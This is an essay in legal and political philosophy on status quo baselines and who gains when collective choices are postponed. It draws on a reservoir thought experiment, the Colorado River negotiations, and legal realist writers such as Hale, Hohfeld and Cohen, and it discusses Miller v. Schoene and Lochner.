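# Status quo baselines and who gains when collective choices are postponed

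## What a baseline is and what it means to postpone a choice

People who use a status quo baseline measure gains and losses from the way things stand now. Lawmakers, judges and economists do this constantly, mostly without comment. Measured this way, a tax takes money from someone, a subsidy gives money to someone, and a body that postpones a decision seems to do neither. Critics in law, tax theory and political philosophy dispute the last point. They argue that existing property, income and office rest on rules that the state made and enforces, so leaving those rules alone is also a state action, and it often favours people who already do well under them. The view they reject, called status quo neutrality, is that leaving existing arrangements alone takes no side while changing them does.

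Suppose a town has built a reservoir that can supply 100 units of water a year. The council is considering three uses for the water: taps for a new housing estate, a cannery, and irrigation for smallholders downstream. No plan gets a majority, and the council postpones the decision until spring. An old bylaw lets anyone who owns land on the bank draw water for use on that land, but only one farm, upstream where the river widens into the reservoir, has a pump. In the meantime, the farm continues to draw 60 units a year.

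The *holdings* of a person, firm or state are what it controls, such as land, money, offices or machines. The farm holds its land, its pump and its right under the bylaw. The *incumbent* is whoever has an above-average share of the holdings in dispute when a body postpones a choice, which here is the farm. The term implies no criticism and depends on what is in dispute, so a farmer deep in debt can be the incumbent over water even if the cannery's owner is far richer. The *fallback* is what happens if the council reaches no decision. In this case, the bylaw stands and the pump runs. Writers on voting call the fallback the reversion point, and writers on bargaining call it the disagreement point. *Postponement* means leaving a collective choice open for later, as distinct from deciding against change.

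The *baseline* is the state of affairs from which people measure gains, losses, burdens and interventions. Suppose a councillor proposes limiting the farm, which now draws 60 units of water, to 30. Two people can agree on all the quantities and still describe the proposal differently. Measured from the farm's current use, it takes away 30 units. Measured from an equal division among the four parties, 25 units each, it leaves the farm 5 units above its share. Law & Liberty's *Regulate Now, Obey the Law Later* discusses a real case, in which regulatory costs of many billions of dollars can be seen as either a heavy new burden or nothing beyond what the law already required, depending on the baseline.

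### Three things called the status quo

A person who defends "the status quo" may mean present holdings (the farm has 60 units and the others have none), present rules (the bylaw), or what will happen if nobody changes the rules. These three would coincide if nothing else changed, but around the reservoir they diverge within a year or two.

The division of water can change while the bylaw stays the same. The bylaw sets no limit, so the farm can buy a second pump and go up to 90 units. Or the cannery can buy a strip of bank and install its own pump, which would shrink the farm's advantage. To keep the division fixed, the council would have to pass a new bylaw that caps the farm at 60 units and bars new pumps. Even then, a run of dry years that cut the supply to 50 units would reduce what the farm has. A citizen who asks the council simply to leave things alone is asking for the path, including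 whatever it does to everyone's holdings.

Political scientists call one version of this policy drift. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) defines it as a change in a policy's outcomes that comes from failure to update its rules as circumstances change. For example, inflation erodes the value of the US minimum wage when Congress does not raise it, a stock example that Hacker and Pierson also use in *Stalemate State*. James Buchanan, an economist who asked how an existing order could change to the benefit of nearly everyone in it, likewise wrote of "an evolving status quo" in *The Limits of Liberty*.

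American regulators mostly use "baseline" to mean the path events would take without a new rule. The US Environmental Protection Agency (2017) defined it as the "best assessment of the world absent the proposed regulation or policy action". Circular A-4, the federal manual for weighing the costs and benefits of regulations, takes a similar approach. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) compared the 2003 text with a proposed revision and found that both encourage agencies to forecast the world without the rule, allowing for changes in markets and other regulations. This convention is sensible because agencies then credit a rule only with the difference it makes. But whoever makes the forecast must decide which future events to treat as given.

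In *Forty Most Asked Questions Concerning CEQ's National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (1981), the Council on Environmental Quality told federal agencies that "no action" had two meanings in environmental review. It meant continuing present management if a plan was already in operation, and not going ahead with the project if one was proposed. The Council has since withdrawn the guidance, but its advice to include the predictable actions that others would take as a result of inaction still seems right. If refusing a railway would lead to a road and more lorries, the lorries count as part of refusing. By the same reasoning, if the farm will foreseeably buy a second pump during the council's delay, that pump counts as part of the delay.

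Judges face this problem when someone asks them to suspend a new law until they have ruled on it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, concurring in *Labrador v. Poe* (2024), listed four versions of the status quo that a court might preserve in the meantime: the situation before the law passed, after it passed but before any injunction, after the trial court ruled on an injunction, or after the appeals court did. He thought each defensible and found no principled reason to prefer one across all cases. A fixed rule would also cause problems, because courts that always restored the position before enactment would block some plainly valid laws for years, and courts that always left new laws in force would let some plainly unlawful ones bind people for just as long.

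The Colorado River is a larger version of the reservoir example. Seven US states share it, and the 2007 operating rules for its two main reservoirs expire at the end of 2026. In January 2026 the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, set out the options in *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026). One of them, as the law requires, was "no action". The Bureau noted that this option would roughly restore the guidance in force before 2007 rather than continue current operations. It would also cap shortages in the downstream states at 600,000 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot). The Bureau had separately designed a plan that it could carry out in 2027 if the water users adopted no new agreement, with shortages of up to 1.48 million acre-feet a year. Present practice, the legal default and a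 workable response to failed talks were therefore all different, and the shortages for the downstream states under the last two differed by up to 880,000 acre-feet a year.

### Four claims that people run together

Arguments against status quo neutrality tend to combine four claims:

1. Inaction is a choice.
2. This inaction benefits incumbents.
3. Present holdings have no presumption of justice.
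4. Postponement therefore needs as much justification as action.

The opening claim is nearly a truism, but accepting it does not commit a reader to the conclusion, because each claim can be true while the next is false.

The council knows that the pump is running, has the power to stop it, and adjourns. In any ordinary sense, it has chosen to let the pump run. Administrative lawyers describe government agencies in the same way. Sunstein and Vermeule (2014), in *The Law of "Not Now"*, discuss agencies that "decide not to decide", sometimes at a risk to public health or national security. The claim is weaker where many people must agree. Each councillor voted for some plan, and perhaps none of them wanted the farm to keep its 60 units. The council chose in the sense that a majority could have ended the delay, but that doesn't mean anyone preferred the result.

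Whether postponing a choice helps the incumbent depends on the fallback, which has to be looked up case by case. If the farm had, instead of the open-ended bylaw, a licence that lapsed on 31 December unless the council renewed it, an adjournment in November would shut the pump. The incumbent would lose, even though the council had decided no more than before. *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, a study of Buchanan's case for requiring unanimity before a constitution changes, separates two complaints for a similar reason. Critics object that such a rule treats the options unequally, because the existing arrangement needs fewer supporters than any rival, and that it treats persons unequally, because those who like the existing arrangement can impose it on the rest. With the lapsing licence, a voting rule that favours the fallback works against the farm.

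The deadlock over the Colorado River hurt some existing users badly and largely spared others. When talks collapsed in February 2026, Arizona's negotiator said the downstream states had offered to cut their allocations by 27% (Arizona), 17% (Nevada) and 10% (California), and complained that the upstream states would make no firm commitment to cut theirs, according to Colorado Politics' *Deadlocked* (2026). In August the federal government imposed cuts of 27.1%, 16.7% and 10% on the same three states and required them to conserve and store at least 700,000 acre-feet more, according to the National Law Review's *Interior's Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026). Under the plan the government had formalised three weeks earlier, the upstream states faced only voluntary targets totalling 200,000 acre-feet, according to KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts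 on lower Colorado River states* (2026). The downstream states thus took roughly the cuts they had offered, but without a deal. This doesn't settle who was right or who will win in the end. Colorado's commissioner protested that her side was being asked to solve a problem it had not created "with water we don't have", and Nevada sued within days. But it does show that "the users who already have water" is too coarse a category, because the same delay affected two groups of them quite differently.

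Even if delay does benefit the farm, the farm may have a rightful claim to the water. Perhaps the town flooded part of the farm's land to make the reservoir and promised water in return. Delay then benefits someone the town had reason to benefit, and showing that the farm gains is not enough to show that the delay is wrong. Whether holdings in general should be presumed just is a large question in political philosophy, and the fact that delay favours their holders cannot settle it.

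Finally, suppose that the farm has no such title and owes its stretch of bank to a clerk's error. Postponement may still need less justification than action, because an engineer will report in three months on whether the dam leaks, pipes to the housing estate would be very expensive to move once laid, and the council has one clerk and a dozen other items before it. These reasons don't depend on what the farm deserves. A critic therefore can't conclude that delay needs as much justification as action just because present holdings have no presumption of justice. The critic must also show that nothing else separates the two in the case at hand, which is sometimes true. They could differ in reversibility, in the information available, in the effort of deciding, or in how they affect the plans people have built around the present rules.

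American courts have come close to both answers. In *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), the Supreme Court seemed to hold that an agency deciding whether to decide may weigh only the factors relevant to the decision itself, which is close to requiring the same justification for postponing as for deciding. In *Heckler v. Chaney*, it treated an agency's refusal to enforce as presumptively unreviewable. The Regulatory Review's *How Should We Judge Agencies' Decisions "Not to Decide?"* describes this tension. Sunstein and Vermeule lean towards giving agencies latitude, because agencies with limited resources must set priorities. They would let agencies act on their own view of good timing unless Congress has indicated otherwise. Judges also postpone decisions deliberately. In *Living to Fight Another Day*, Dixon and Issacharoff (2016) find deferral strategies in some of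 the most successful recent systems of constitutional review, including those of Germany, India and Colombia. They add that deferral is risky when it only delays an inevitable conflict.

### Postponement, refusal, provisional decisions and freezes

On the night of the council meeting, a postponement and a refusal look identical because the pump runs either way. But a refusal rejects the other plans and closes the matter, so the farm can borrow against its 60 units with some confidence. If the council postpones instead, the farm has to plan for the possibility of losing those units, and the cannery has a reason to keep lobbying. *Deciding not to Decide*, by Ginsburg and Dixon, describes how drafters of constitutions deliberately leave questions open by writing that a matter shall be regulated "by law", which leaves nearly all of the substance to future legislators. A council that adjourns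 the same item every spring for twenty years has in practice refused without ever having to defend the refusal.

A provisional decision changes the allocation now and sets a date to review it. The US Interior Department (2026) made one for the Colorado River on 21 August 2026, when it issued operating guidelines for 2027 and 2028 within a ten-year framework. The upstream governors had already said that the framework "does not represent a final solution". The seven states have still postponed their own agreement, and the downstream states must accept new allocations in the meantime.

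A freeze limits what parties can do while the choice stays open. If the council bans all pumping until spring, the farm stops too, and it loses the most because it was drawing the most. If the council bans only new pumps, the farm keeps its 60 units and the cannery cannot start pumping. The council could call either measure a "freeze", though they have opposite effects on the incumbent. Proposals for an AI pause (an agreed or imposed stop on some part of AI development for a limited time) can take either form. So can proposals for a long reflection, in which humanity would put off its largest irreversible decisions until it had worked out what to aim at.

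The length of the interval matters as much as its form. Kavanaugh wrote that a final ruling on a new law often takes one to three years or even longer, and he considered the law's status in the meantime very important. In AI, a great deal of computing equipment, models and the wealth they bring can change hands in that time. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. AI development will continue until then. In a September 2026 post on measuring its pace, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of the company's own AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though it relied on its own models for the ratings.

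## Property and contract as creations of law: the legal realist argument

In the reservoir example, the council could adjourn and leave the farm's water alone because a bylaw already allowed the farm to pump it. Critics of status quo neutrality think nearly all wealth depends on law in a similar way. Their argument comes mainly from legal realism, a school of American legal thought, strongest in the 1920s and 1930s, that treats property and contract as policy choices made by law. Robert Hale, a lawyer and economist at Columbia University, gave the best-known version in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), a review of a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver. Carver wanted government to enforce contracts, prevent deception and regulate monopoly prices, but not to make anyone work or, with rare exceptions, to steer industry. Under this scheme, people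 seem to face little coercion from the state and none from each other. Hale accepted much of Carver's economics but rejected that description of the scheme.

### One worker and one factory owner

Hale began by observing that when a government protects a property right, it leaves the owner alone and forces everyone else to keep off unless the owner consents. Carver had described this as protecting owners from violence, but the law forbids much more than that. The police will remove someone who walks into an empty factory at night and quietly uses a lathe, even though she has hurt nobody.

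The owner can also lift the prohibition for a particular person and charge for doing so. Hale's smallest example is a customer who pays five cents for legal permission to eat a bag of peanuts, and his larger example is a job.

A worker, Ida, has no savings or land, and a man named Cobb owns a shoe factory. No law forbids Ida to eat, but every loaf in town belongs to somebody, and the law forbids her to take one without the owner's consent. The owners may give her bread, but they don't have to. She can't grow her own food because every field has an owner too. She could make and sell shoes, but making enough to live on takes machines, which belong to Cobb or another manufacturer. So she works for one of them and usually gives up any claim to the shoes she makes. Hale concluded that the law of property "coerces people into working for factory owners".

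The same law brings Cobb his revenue, since his customers must pay for shoes or go without them. Hale compared this to a tax on tobacco, which people regard as compulsory even though a smoker can escape it by giving up smoking.

Ida can also put pressure on Cobb, because he needs workers and she can refuse to work for him. Hale thought that if Cobb pays her more than it takes to keep her fit for work, he does so either out of generosity and a sense of obligation or because he fears that she will leave. If he does it out of fear, Hale held, she is coercing him. Hale called income "the price paid for not using one's coercive weapons." Workers withhold labour, customers withhold cash, and owners withhold land and machines, and what each of them earns depends on how much continued withholding would hurt the others.

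The law affects Ida's wage by changing what she can earn without Cobb. Suppose her work adds $10 a day to his receipts, and her best alternative is a laundry job at $4. Any wage between $4 and $10 leaves both better off than no bargain. If the town opened a common field where she could raise food worth $6 a day, the lowest wage she would accept would rise to $6. If the courts instead enforced a contract that barred her from working for anyone else this year, her fallback would drop to almost nothing. Her skill, his machines and the price of shoes would be the same in either case. The wage within the range depends on how well each of them bargains, but if the council postpones its decision about the field, the bottom of the range stays at $4, which benefits Cobb.

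The economist Carver measured a worker's productivity by how far output would fall if that worker left and a marginal labourer took their place. Hale thought this measured the damage the worker could threaten. Carver hoped to raise low wages by making unskilled labour scarcer, through education and limits on immigration, and to lower interest by encouraging thrift. Hale noted that these measures would strengthen some people's bargaining power and weaken others', while Carver showed little interest in changing the legal arrangements that decided who had what power.

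Hale used the example of a streetcar conductor to show how his argument bears on the choice of a baseline. The conductor hands one passenger $4.95 in change and another five cents, which looks like favouritism only if one ignores that the first paid with a five-dollar bill and the second with a dime. Similarly, a tax of $9,990,000 on an income of $10 million looks monstrous beside no tax on an income of $10,000 if one counts only what each person pays. Hale thought it would look different to someone who remembered that legal arrangements had given both people their incomes. He limited the point to income that does not serve as an incentive to produce, and he allowed that something else might justify the gap. Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel later built a theory of taxation on a similar idea.

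### Hohfeld on liberties and claims

Ten years before Hale's essay, the law professor Wesley Hohfeld had worked out a vocabulary that makes its steps more exact. He complained that lawyers used the one word "right" for several different things. In his scheme, every legal position that one person holds has a matching position held by someone else. (He called a liberty a "privilege".)

| One person has | The other person has | Between Cobb and Ida |
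|---|---|---|
| a claim | a duty | Cobb has a claim that Ida stay out of the factory, and she has a duty to stay out. |
| a liberty | no claim | Cobb may leave his machines idle, and Ida has no claim that he run them. |
| a power | a liability | Cobb can let Ida in and so end her duty to stay out. Her legal position is open to change by him. |
| an immunity | a disability | Ida cannot make the machines hers by declaring them so, and Cobb is safe from her trying. |

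Hale's remark that an owner can lift the prohibition on others describes a power in this sense. The row on liberties matters most for arguments about inaction. If the law gives Cobb the liberty to leave his machines idle, Ida has no claim that he use them. Even if the legislature has never considered idle machines, there is a definite legal answer to whether Cobb must use them, and it favours him.

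Hohfeld also showed that a liberty to do something carries no guarantee that others will let one do it. Suppose the owners of a shrimp salad tell a guest that he may eat it if he can, but they do not promise to let go of the dish. Neither side wrongs the other, whether he gets some or they keep hold of the dish. Hohfeld criticized judges for overlooking this distinction. In *Quinn v. Leathem*, a case about a union boycott, Lord Lindley inferred from a trader's liberty to deal with willing customers that everyone else had a general duty not to interfere. Hohfeld answered that the duty does not follow from the liberty, so judges who want to impose it have to defend it on grounds of justice and policy.

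Like the guest, the farm on the reservoir has a liberty but no claim. The bylaw lets it draw water without entitling it to any particular quantity. If the cannery bought a strip of bank and pumped first, the farm might get 30 units instead of 60, and under the bylaw nobody would have wronged it. A farmer who calls the 60 units "my water" is asserting a right that the law has not given him.

Still, Hohfeld's scheme alone can't establish Hale's conclusion. A liberty exists by definition wherever no law forbids an act, so someone who thinks the state is absent in such cases can accept every row of the table. Showing that the state is present requires Hale's point about the police at the factory gate. Scholars have usually read Hohfeld as an early realist, but Sichelman (2021), in *Wesley Hohfeld's Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, places the scheme closer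 to, though not fully within, legal formalism, which is roughly the view that judges can reason to answers from legal concepts. That seems right insofar as the table sorts legal positions without specifying who ought to hold them.

### Cohen on property as a form of government

Morris Cohen, a philosopher at the City College of New York, took up the political side of the argument in *Property and Sovereignty* (Cohen, 1927), a lecture to law students. Lawyers treat property as private law and sovereignty as public law, following a Roman distinction between *dominium*, an individual's rule over things, and *imperium*, a prince's rule over people. Cohen pointed out that feudal lords had held both, since a lord's land came with a court and the right to decide whom a ward married. Cohen thought that modern owners keep some of this authority. He wrote that "dominion over things is also imperium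 over our fellow human beings", because whoever controls what other people need can make them do what he wants.

Cohen also considered time, which Hale's essay leaves mostly in the background. Most goods wear out or get eaten fairly soon, so a law that protected only existing possessions would soon have little to protect. Property law also determines who will acquire goods that nobody has made yet. Cohen's example was a court ruling that lets a gas company earn 6% on the money it has invested. The ruling assigns the company a share of future output, and he described owners of such assets as having powers "to tax the future social product". A delay can therefore do more than preserve a division of wealth. If the legislature takes a year to decide who should control Cobb's factory, Cobb collects that year's profits and can buy a second factory with them.

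Cohen did not think that any of this counted against private property as such. He said that civilised life may need compulsion in the economy as it does in politics, and he demanded that people judge property law by the same ethical standards as any other form of government. Because long possession creates expectations, he even thought that any existing form of property had a claim to continue until someone showed that changing it was worth the effort.

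Some later writers think that Cohen conflated the two kinds of authority. Merrill, in *Property and Sovereignty, Information and Audience*, agrees that private property and political sovereignty are alternative forms of government, but faults Cohen for suggesting that a society gets more of one by having less of the other. Merrill's correction supports Hale, because people who want strong property rights in their dealings with strangers and trading partners will want a good deal of help from the state. Cobb's factory, for example, would be worth much less without trespass law and courts that enforce his sales.

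*Property and Sovereignty: How to Tell the Difference*, which draws on Kant, makes a more awkward objection. Owners and sovereigns both tell others what to do, but over different matters, and equating them causes confusion. Cobb's title to his machines lets him decide who uses them, but gives him no authority over how Ida votes or where she worships. This correctly describes what a title is, but if Cobb is the only employer for miles, he can in practice make her vote or her church a condition of the job unless some other law stops him. The extent of an owner's authority depends on the surrounding rules and on how many other employers there are.

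### The kidney objection

In *Are Markets Coercive?* (*Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, 2026), the philosopher Matt Zwolinski tests Hale's argument on a harder case, a person's right over her own body. Hale calls property coercive because the state enforces the owner's right to exclude, which narrows what other people can do. The state enforces rights over the body in the same way. It will stop a patient who is dying of kidney failure from taking a healthy stranger's kidney. By Hale's reasoning, a stranger who refuses to donate is coercing the patient. Zwolinski thinks this looks like a *reductio*, a demonstration that a premise is wrong because it leads to an absurd conclusion.

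Hale's followers can accept the conclusion, I think, without much embarrassment.

He warned readers that "to call an act coercive is not by any means to condemn it". He used the word this way because, if "coercion" covers only pressure that breaches a duty, people must settle what they owe each other before they can apply the word, so it can't help them work that out. For example, if a motorist says, "Pay me a thousand dollars and I will take care not to hit you," most people would call this a threat because the motorist already owes them that care. Someone who says that Cobb doesn't coerce Ida because he owes her nothing has assumed the point in dispute.

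The best reply is that the law does restrain the patient and is right to do so. Cutting into someone's body is far more serious than using her lathe, and people have excellent reasons to want protection from it. Those reasons justify the stranger's right even though the state uses force to uphold it. Cobb's title to the factory also needs reasons, and there may be good ones. On this reply, the kidney case defeats critics who infer directly from "markets are coercive" that "markets are unjust", but Hale did not make that inference.

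Hale's essay has a weak spot. He held that the law creates the owner's power to withhold machines but neither creates nor destroys the workers' power to withhold their labour. Yet people's control of their own bodies needs legal protection too. Ida can walk out of Cobb's factory because no law lets him drag her back, whereas the law of slavery let owners do that. Enslaved people could still work slowly, so some of the power to withhold labour is physical, as Hale said, but the freedom to quit and look for another job is largely legal.

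Zwolinski also complains that if coercion is everywhere, the word can't pick out the arrangements that deserve criticism. The way people, including Hale, have used the word gives this some support. In *The Economy as a System of Power and Its Legal Bases*, a systematic restatement of Hale's work, Samuels (1973) stressed that he meant "coercion" neutrally. But he added that almost nobody can handle the term without emotion, and that Hale often joined his neutral propositions to value judgements, so that together they seemed to call for government action.

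Zwolinski agrees with Hale that markets coerce, but he argues that how much this matters depends on whether people have alternatives, whether vital interests are at stake and how widely power is spread. The pressure on Ida is slight if she can choose among five shoe factories and draw unemployment benefit in the meantime, but serious if Cobb owns the only factory in town, along with the houses and the shop. Zwolinski thinks people should worry about coercion in cases such as company towns, labour markets with a single employer and mandatory arbitration in bad faith, but often not in a competitive market with a decent safety net. He thinks this defends markets better than the common libertarian claim that voluntary exchange is never coercive, because anyone who holds that claim will struggle to explain why competition is preferable to monopoly.

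Zwolinski is closer to Hale than he makes it sound. Hale had already written that an employer's threat is stronger the harder it is to find another job. Hale's essay lacks a standard for telling tolerable pressure from intolerable pressure, and Zwolinski supplies one. But a legislature has to enact and fund a safety net, so a defence of markets that relies on one does not apply to the market that exists while the legislature is still debating the safety net.

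### What the argument proves

Hale's argument supports, with a qualification, the conclusion that law shapes every distribution of wealth. Readers can also conclude from it that no distribution has any moral standing, so that a government may rearrange holdings as it likes, but his argument does not support this.

Governments are not the only source of rules. Cato Unbound's *Extra-Legal Institutions and Classical Liberal "Liberty"* (2007) makes this objection and cites Robert Ellickson's study of ranchers in Shasta County, California, who settled many disputes over stray cattle by neighbourly custom and paid little attention to the law. People can evidently hold things, and respect what others hold, without a court. Custom of this kind works better for cattle than for the patents, franchises and business goodwill that Cohen gave as examples of modern property. It also has its own penalties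 for people who ignore it. The objection therefore narrows Hale's claim but does not overturn it, because every distribution still depends on somebody's rules, and in an industrial economy the state makes and enforces most of the important ones.

A rule made by lawmakers can also be morally justified, perhaps because it rewards effort or lets people plan their lives. The law forbids murder, for example, but few people infer that their moral claim to stay alive comes from the legislature. Hale thought that many inequalities of income encourage production that benefits others. He also thought that someone who had paid full price for an asset deserved more sympathy on losing it than someone who had got it for nothing, though he pointed out that the law offers no such protection to people who lose an ordinary job. He did not present reform as an escape from coercion. Handing control of a factory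 to public officials or a union, he wrote, would transfer the power to constrain people from one group to another without increasing or reducing it.

Hale rules out defending Cobb's income on the ground that the government left him alone, because the government guarded his gate all year. Anyone who defends the income has to say what he did to earn it or what good comes of letting him keep it, and anyone who attacks it has to say what is wrong with it. The argument strongly supports the claim that inaction is a choice, because it describes what officials are doing while a decision is postponed. Whether the inaction helps incumbents still depends on the fallback.

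### Later uses of Hale

Hale first influenced courts in disputes over the prices charged by gas, electricity and railway companies. Under *Smyth v. Ames* (1898), such a company could charge enough to earn a fair return on the fair value of its property. Hale was among the best-known critics of this formula, which is circular if fair value means market value. Suppose investors expect 6%. A gas company that earns $60,000 a year is then worth $1 million, and $60,000 is a 6% return. If regulators cut its prices until it earns $30,000, it is worth $500,000, and $30,000 is again a 6% return. Any price passes the test, because the company's value depends on the prices regulators allow. Samuels records that three Supreme Court justices cited two of Hale's articles on valuation with approval in a 1942 concurring opinion.

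The economist John M. Clark adopted the analysis in Hale's 1923 essay in *Social Control of Business*, and the legal philosopher Julius Stone cited Hale for the view that law intervenes powerfully even under perfect laissez-faire. Similar reasoning appears in the Supreme Court's decision in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928) and in later criticism of *Lochner v. New York* (1905).

More recently, Hale has found readers on both left and right. According to Zwolinski, progressive scholars in the Law and Political Economy movement, who study how legal rules distribute wealth and power, use his argument to indict capitalism, and so do "post-liberal" conservatives such as Sohrab Ahmari. The theologian Peter Leithart calls the 1923 essay the theoretical heart of Ahmari's analysis in *Tyranny, Inc.*

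Hale gives both groups a good answer to an employer who says an arbitration clause is a private matter between the firm and its staff. Courts enforce the clause, and lawmakers could tell them to stop. He gives them less help with the indictment itself. One complaint Leithart describes is that hedge funds harm a company's employees by letting its capital run down while paying its shareholders. Corporate law gives the shareholders that control, as Hale would have pointed out. But whether they wrong the employees by using it depends on what a company owes its workers, and a progressive and a post-liberal conservative may disagree about that while accepting everything in Hale's essay.

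## When a government does nothing: Miller v. Schoene, Lochner and the charge of false neutrality

Hale's main example against defenders of laissez-faire was Miller v. Schoene, a Supreme Court case about a tree disease. Cedar rust is a fungus that alternates between red cedars and apple trees. It does little harm to cedars, but it blotches and shrinks apples and can kill an apple tree over several years. It can't spread between trees of the same species, so clearing either species from an area ends the disease there. After a severe outbreak in 1912, Virginia passed the Cedar Rust Act of 1914, which counties and smaller districts could choose to adopt. Where it was adopted, ten landowners could ask the state entomologist to inspect. If he found that cedars within two miles of an orchard threatened the apples, he ordered the cedars' owners to cut them down.

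Casper Miller, a doctor who lived with his mother and sister near New Market, received one of these orders. The economist William Fischel (2004), in *The Law and Economics of Cedar-Apple Rust*, reports that about 200 of the family's trees lined a drive and served as a windbreak. The Millers got $100 for felling the trees and could keep the wood. They got nothing for the loss in their home's value, which they put at $5,000 to $7,000, two to three times an average family's yearly income.

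In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the cedar owners. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone wrote that Virginia had to choose between cedars and orchards wherever they stood dangerously close together. Doing nothing and letting the rust ruin the orchards would have been "none the less a choice". Since the state could not avoid choosing, it could sacrifice the cedars to save trees that the legislature thought more valuable to the public.

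Doing nothing would have meant enforcing the law of trespass against any orchard owner who entered his neighbour's land to cut down the cedars, while giving him no protection from the rust. According to Fischel, colonial Rhode Island let anyone remove barberry, which carries a rust that attacks wheat, from another person's land, but the laws had so many qualifications that they had little effect. A government can therefore protect the host plant, stop protecting it, or cut it down, and people call the first option "doing nothing" mainly because they are used to it.

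Samuels, and later the law professors Michael Seidman and Mark Tushnet, built on Stone's remark. Seidman and Tushnet used it against the "state action" doctrine, under which most constitutional rights bind governments but not private people. If inaction is also state action, they argued, the doctrine has no firm boundary. James McReynolds, one of the most conservative justices, had noticed the problem in Stone's draft. In a marginal note that Fischel found, McReynolds asked Stone to explain the phrase because inaction was not always equivalent to action, but Stone left it unchanged.

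### Market price as an outside standard

Fischel thinks Virginia had a standard outside the law for preferring apples to cedars, namely commercial value, though scholars who cite *Miller* often say it had none. American governments had already ordered people to destroy barberry to save wheat, and currant bushes to save white pine. In Europe, where blackcurrants were worth more than white pines, governments left the pines unprotected. On parts of the Great Plains, where farmers prized cedars as windbreaks, people sometimes cut down derelict apple trees to protect the cedars. Fischel sums up the pattern as "prices made rights". Nearly everyone in Virginia expected the state to favor the apples. In 1914, during his one term in the House of Delegates, Miller himself voted for the Act, which passed 88 to 0. Fischel concludes that Stone's only mistake was to assume that the legislature could have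 done otherwise.

This evidence shows that the choice was easy, but Virginia was still making one. The US Department of Agriculture had recommended removing cedars since 1888, but the state did not require it until 1914, probably in part because severe outbreaks came only once or twice a decade. Even after that, the supervisors of Shenandoah County refused to adopt the Act in one of their districts.

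Fischel's point about prices is harder to answer. Prices normally depend on legal rights, so a rule that gives rights to whatever has the higher price looks circular, like the formula for utility rates that Hale attacked. But apples and cedars acquired their prices on equal legal terms, before growers knew about the rust, so those prices were a fair measure of what people wanted when the disease forced a choice. I think this argument works for the cedars, and it shows that a government can sometimes find a baseline that neither side has rigged. The argument is much weaker in a dispute over wages or working hours, because prices there already reflect the rules that one side wants to change.

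Prices also could not settle who should bear the loss. The orchard owners who drafted the Act agreed to a special tax on their own orchards, initially up to $1 an acre a year, to pay for the cutting and any damages a court awarded. Local courts awarded damages freely, sometimes to people who had wanted their cedars cleared anyway, and the growers began to resist. Virginia's highest court then interpreted the damages clause narrowly, so the Millers received nothing for the standing trees. Compared with what they had before the Act, the Millers lost thousands of dollars. But the legislature had chosen a different baseline by calling the trees a public nuisance, and under that baseline the family had never been entitled to keep them.

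*Miller* also does not support the idea that inaction always favours the powerful. Apples were one of Virginia's main industries, and the growers' committee included Harry Byrd, a newspaper owner who later became governor and senator. Delay hurt him and helped people with cedars in their fence rows.

### Sunstein on *Lochner*

The best-known charge of false neutrality concerns working hours. New York's Bakeshop Act of 1895 barred bakery employees from working more than 10 hours a day or 60 hours a week. Reason's *Lochner and Liberty* recounts how the Supreme Court struck down this limit by five votes to four in *Lochner v. New York* (1905). The Court held that the limit violated the Fourteenth Amendment's protection of freedom of contract. Many lawyers have since treated the case as a warning against judges who impose their own economic views.

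Cass Sunstein, a law professor, gave a different diagnosis in "Lochner's Legacy" (1987) and expanded it in *The Partial Constitution* (1993). He thought the justices went wrong by treating market dealings under the common law (the rules that judges develop case by case) as a natural starting point, and any law that changed the results as a departure from neutrality.

Sunstein believes the Constitution forbids the government to give resources to one group merely because that group has political power. He thinks the justices in *Lochner* applied a similar principle but measured partiality from existing holdings, so a law limiting working hours looked like a transfer from employers to employees. He replies that bakers and their employers were already bargaining under rules of property and contract that courts had made and enforced. Gregory Maggs, in a review also titled *The Partial Constitution*,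 quotes Sunstein's conclusion: "[r]espect for existing distributions is neutral only if existing distributions are themselves neutral."

The baseline also affects how judges read a law that is silent on some point. Peter Strauss (1991), in *Sunstein, Statutes, and the Common Law*, discusses an example from another of Sunstein's books. A state gives injured workers a right to compensation but does not mention employers who fire workers for claiming it. Under the common law, an employer can generally dismiss a worker for any reason. A judge who takes that rule as the baseline reads the silence as permission to fire the claimant, while one who starts from the purpose of the new law reads it as forbidding the dismissal, since few workers will claim if they can be fired for it. Sunstein argues that either reading requires a value judgement. Strauss adds that a black American would find it odd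 to hear that the law first became involved in private discrimination in 1964, when Congress passed the Civil Rights Act.

Sunstein also questioned whether an hours law has to be a transfer. Each baker might prefer a shorter day but fear losing his job to someone who will work longer. A legal limit would then give the bakers the shorter day they wanted, and it might not make their employers poorer.

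In *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* (1937), the Court upheld a minimum wage for women in Washington State. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that taxpayers had to support workers who earned too little to live on, and that the community need not provide "what is in effect a subsidy for unconscionable employers". Suppose a chambermaid needs $15 a week, the hotel pays her $10, and the county gives her the other $5 in relief. A $15 minimum wage takes $5 a week from the hotel if the baseline is her existing contract. But if the baseline is what it costs her to live, the county has been giving the hotel that $5. Sunstein read the decision as rejecting the common-law baseline.

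Robin West's *The Constitution of Reasons* (1994) explains that Sunstein drew two lessons, which are in tension. Courts should defer more to legislatures that try to correct unjust holdings. But common-law rules are also acts of the state, so the Constitution applies to them too. For example, if the owners of a shopping centre use trespass law to shut down public debate, someone might challenge that law as unconstitutional. Sunstein expected legislatures to make most of these changes, because he distinguished what the Constitution requires from what judges are well placed to enforce.

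Maggs doubts that the modern Court revered the status quo, since it had changed police practices, ended prayer in public schools and ordered children bused to new schools. This is a fair complaint about Sunstein's generalisation, but a court can upset some existing arrangements and still use others as its baseline. Maggs also warns that Sunstein's demand for public-spirited reasons could block more reforms than it encourages. That danger seems real if judges apply the test only to new laws, because old property rules would then survive without anyone having to defend them.

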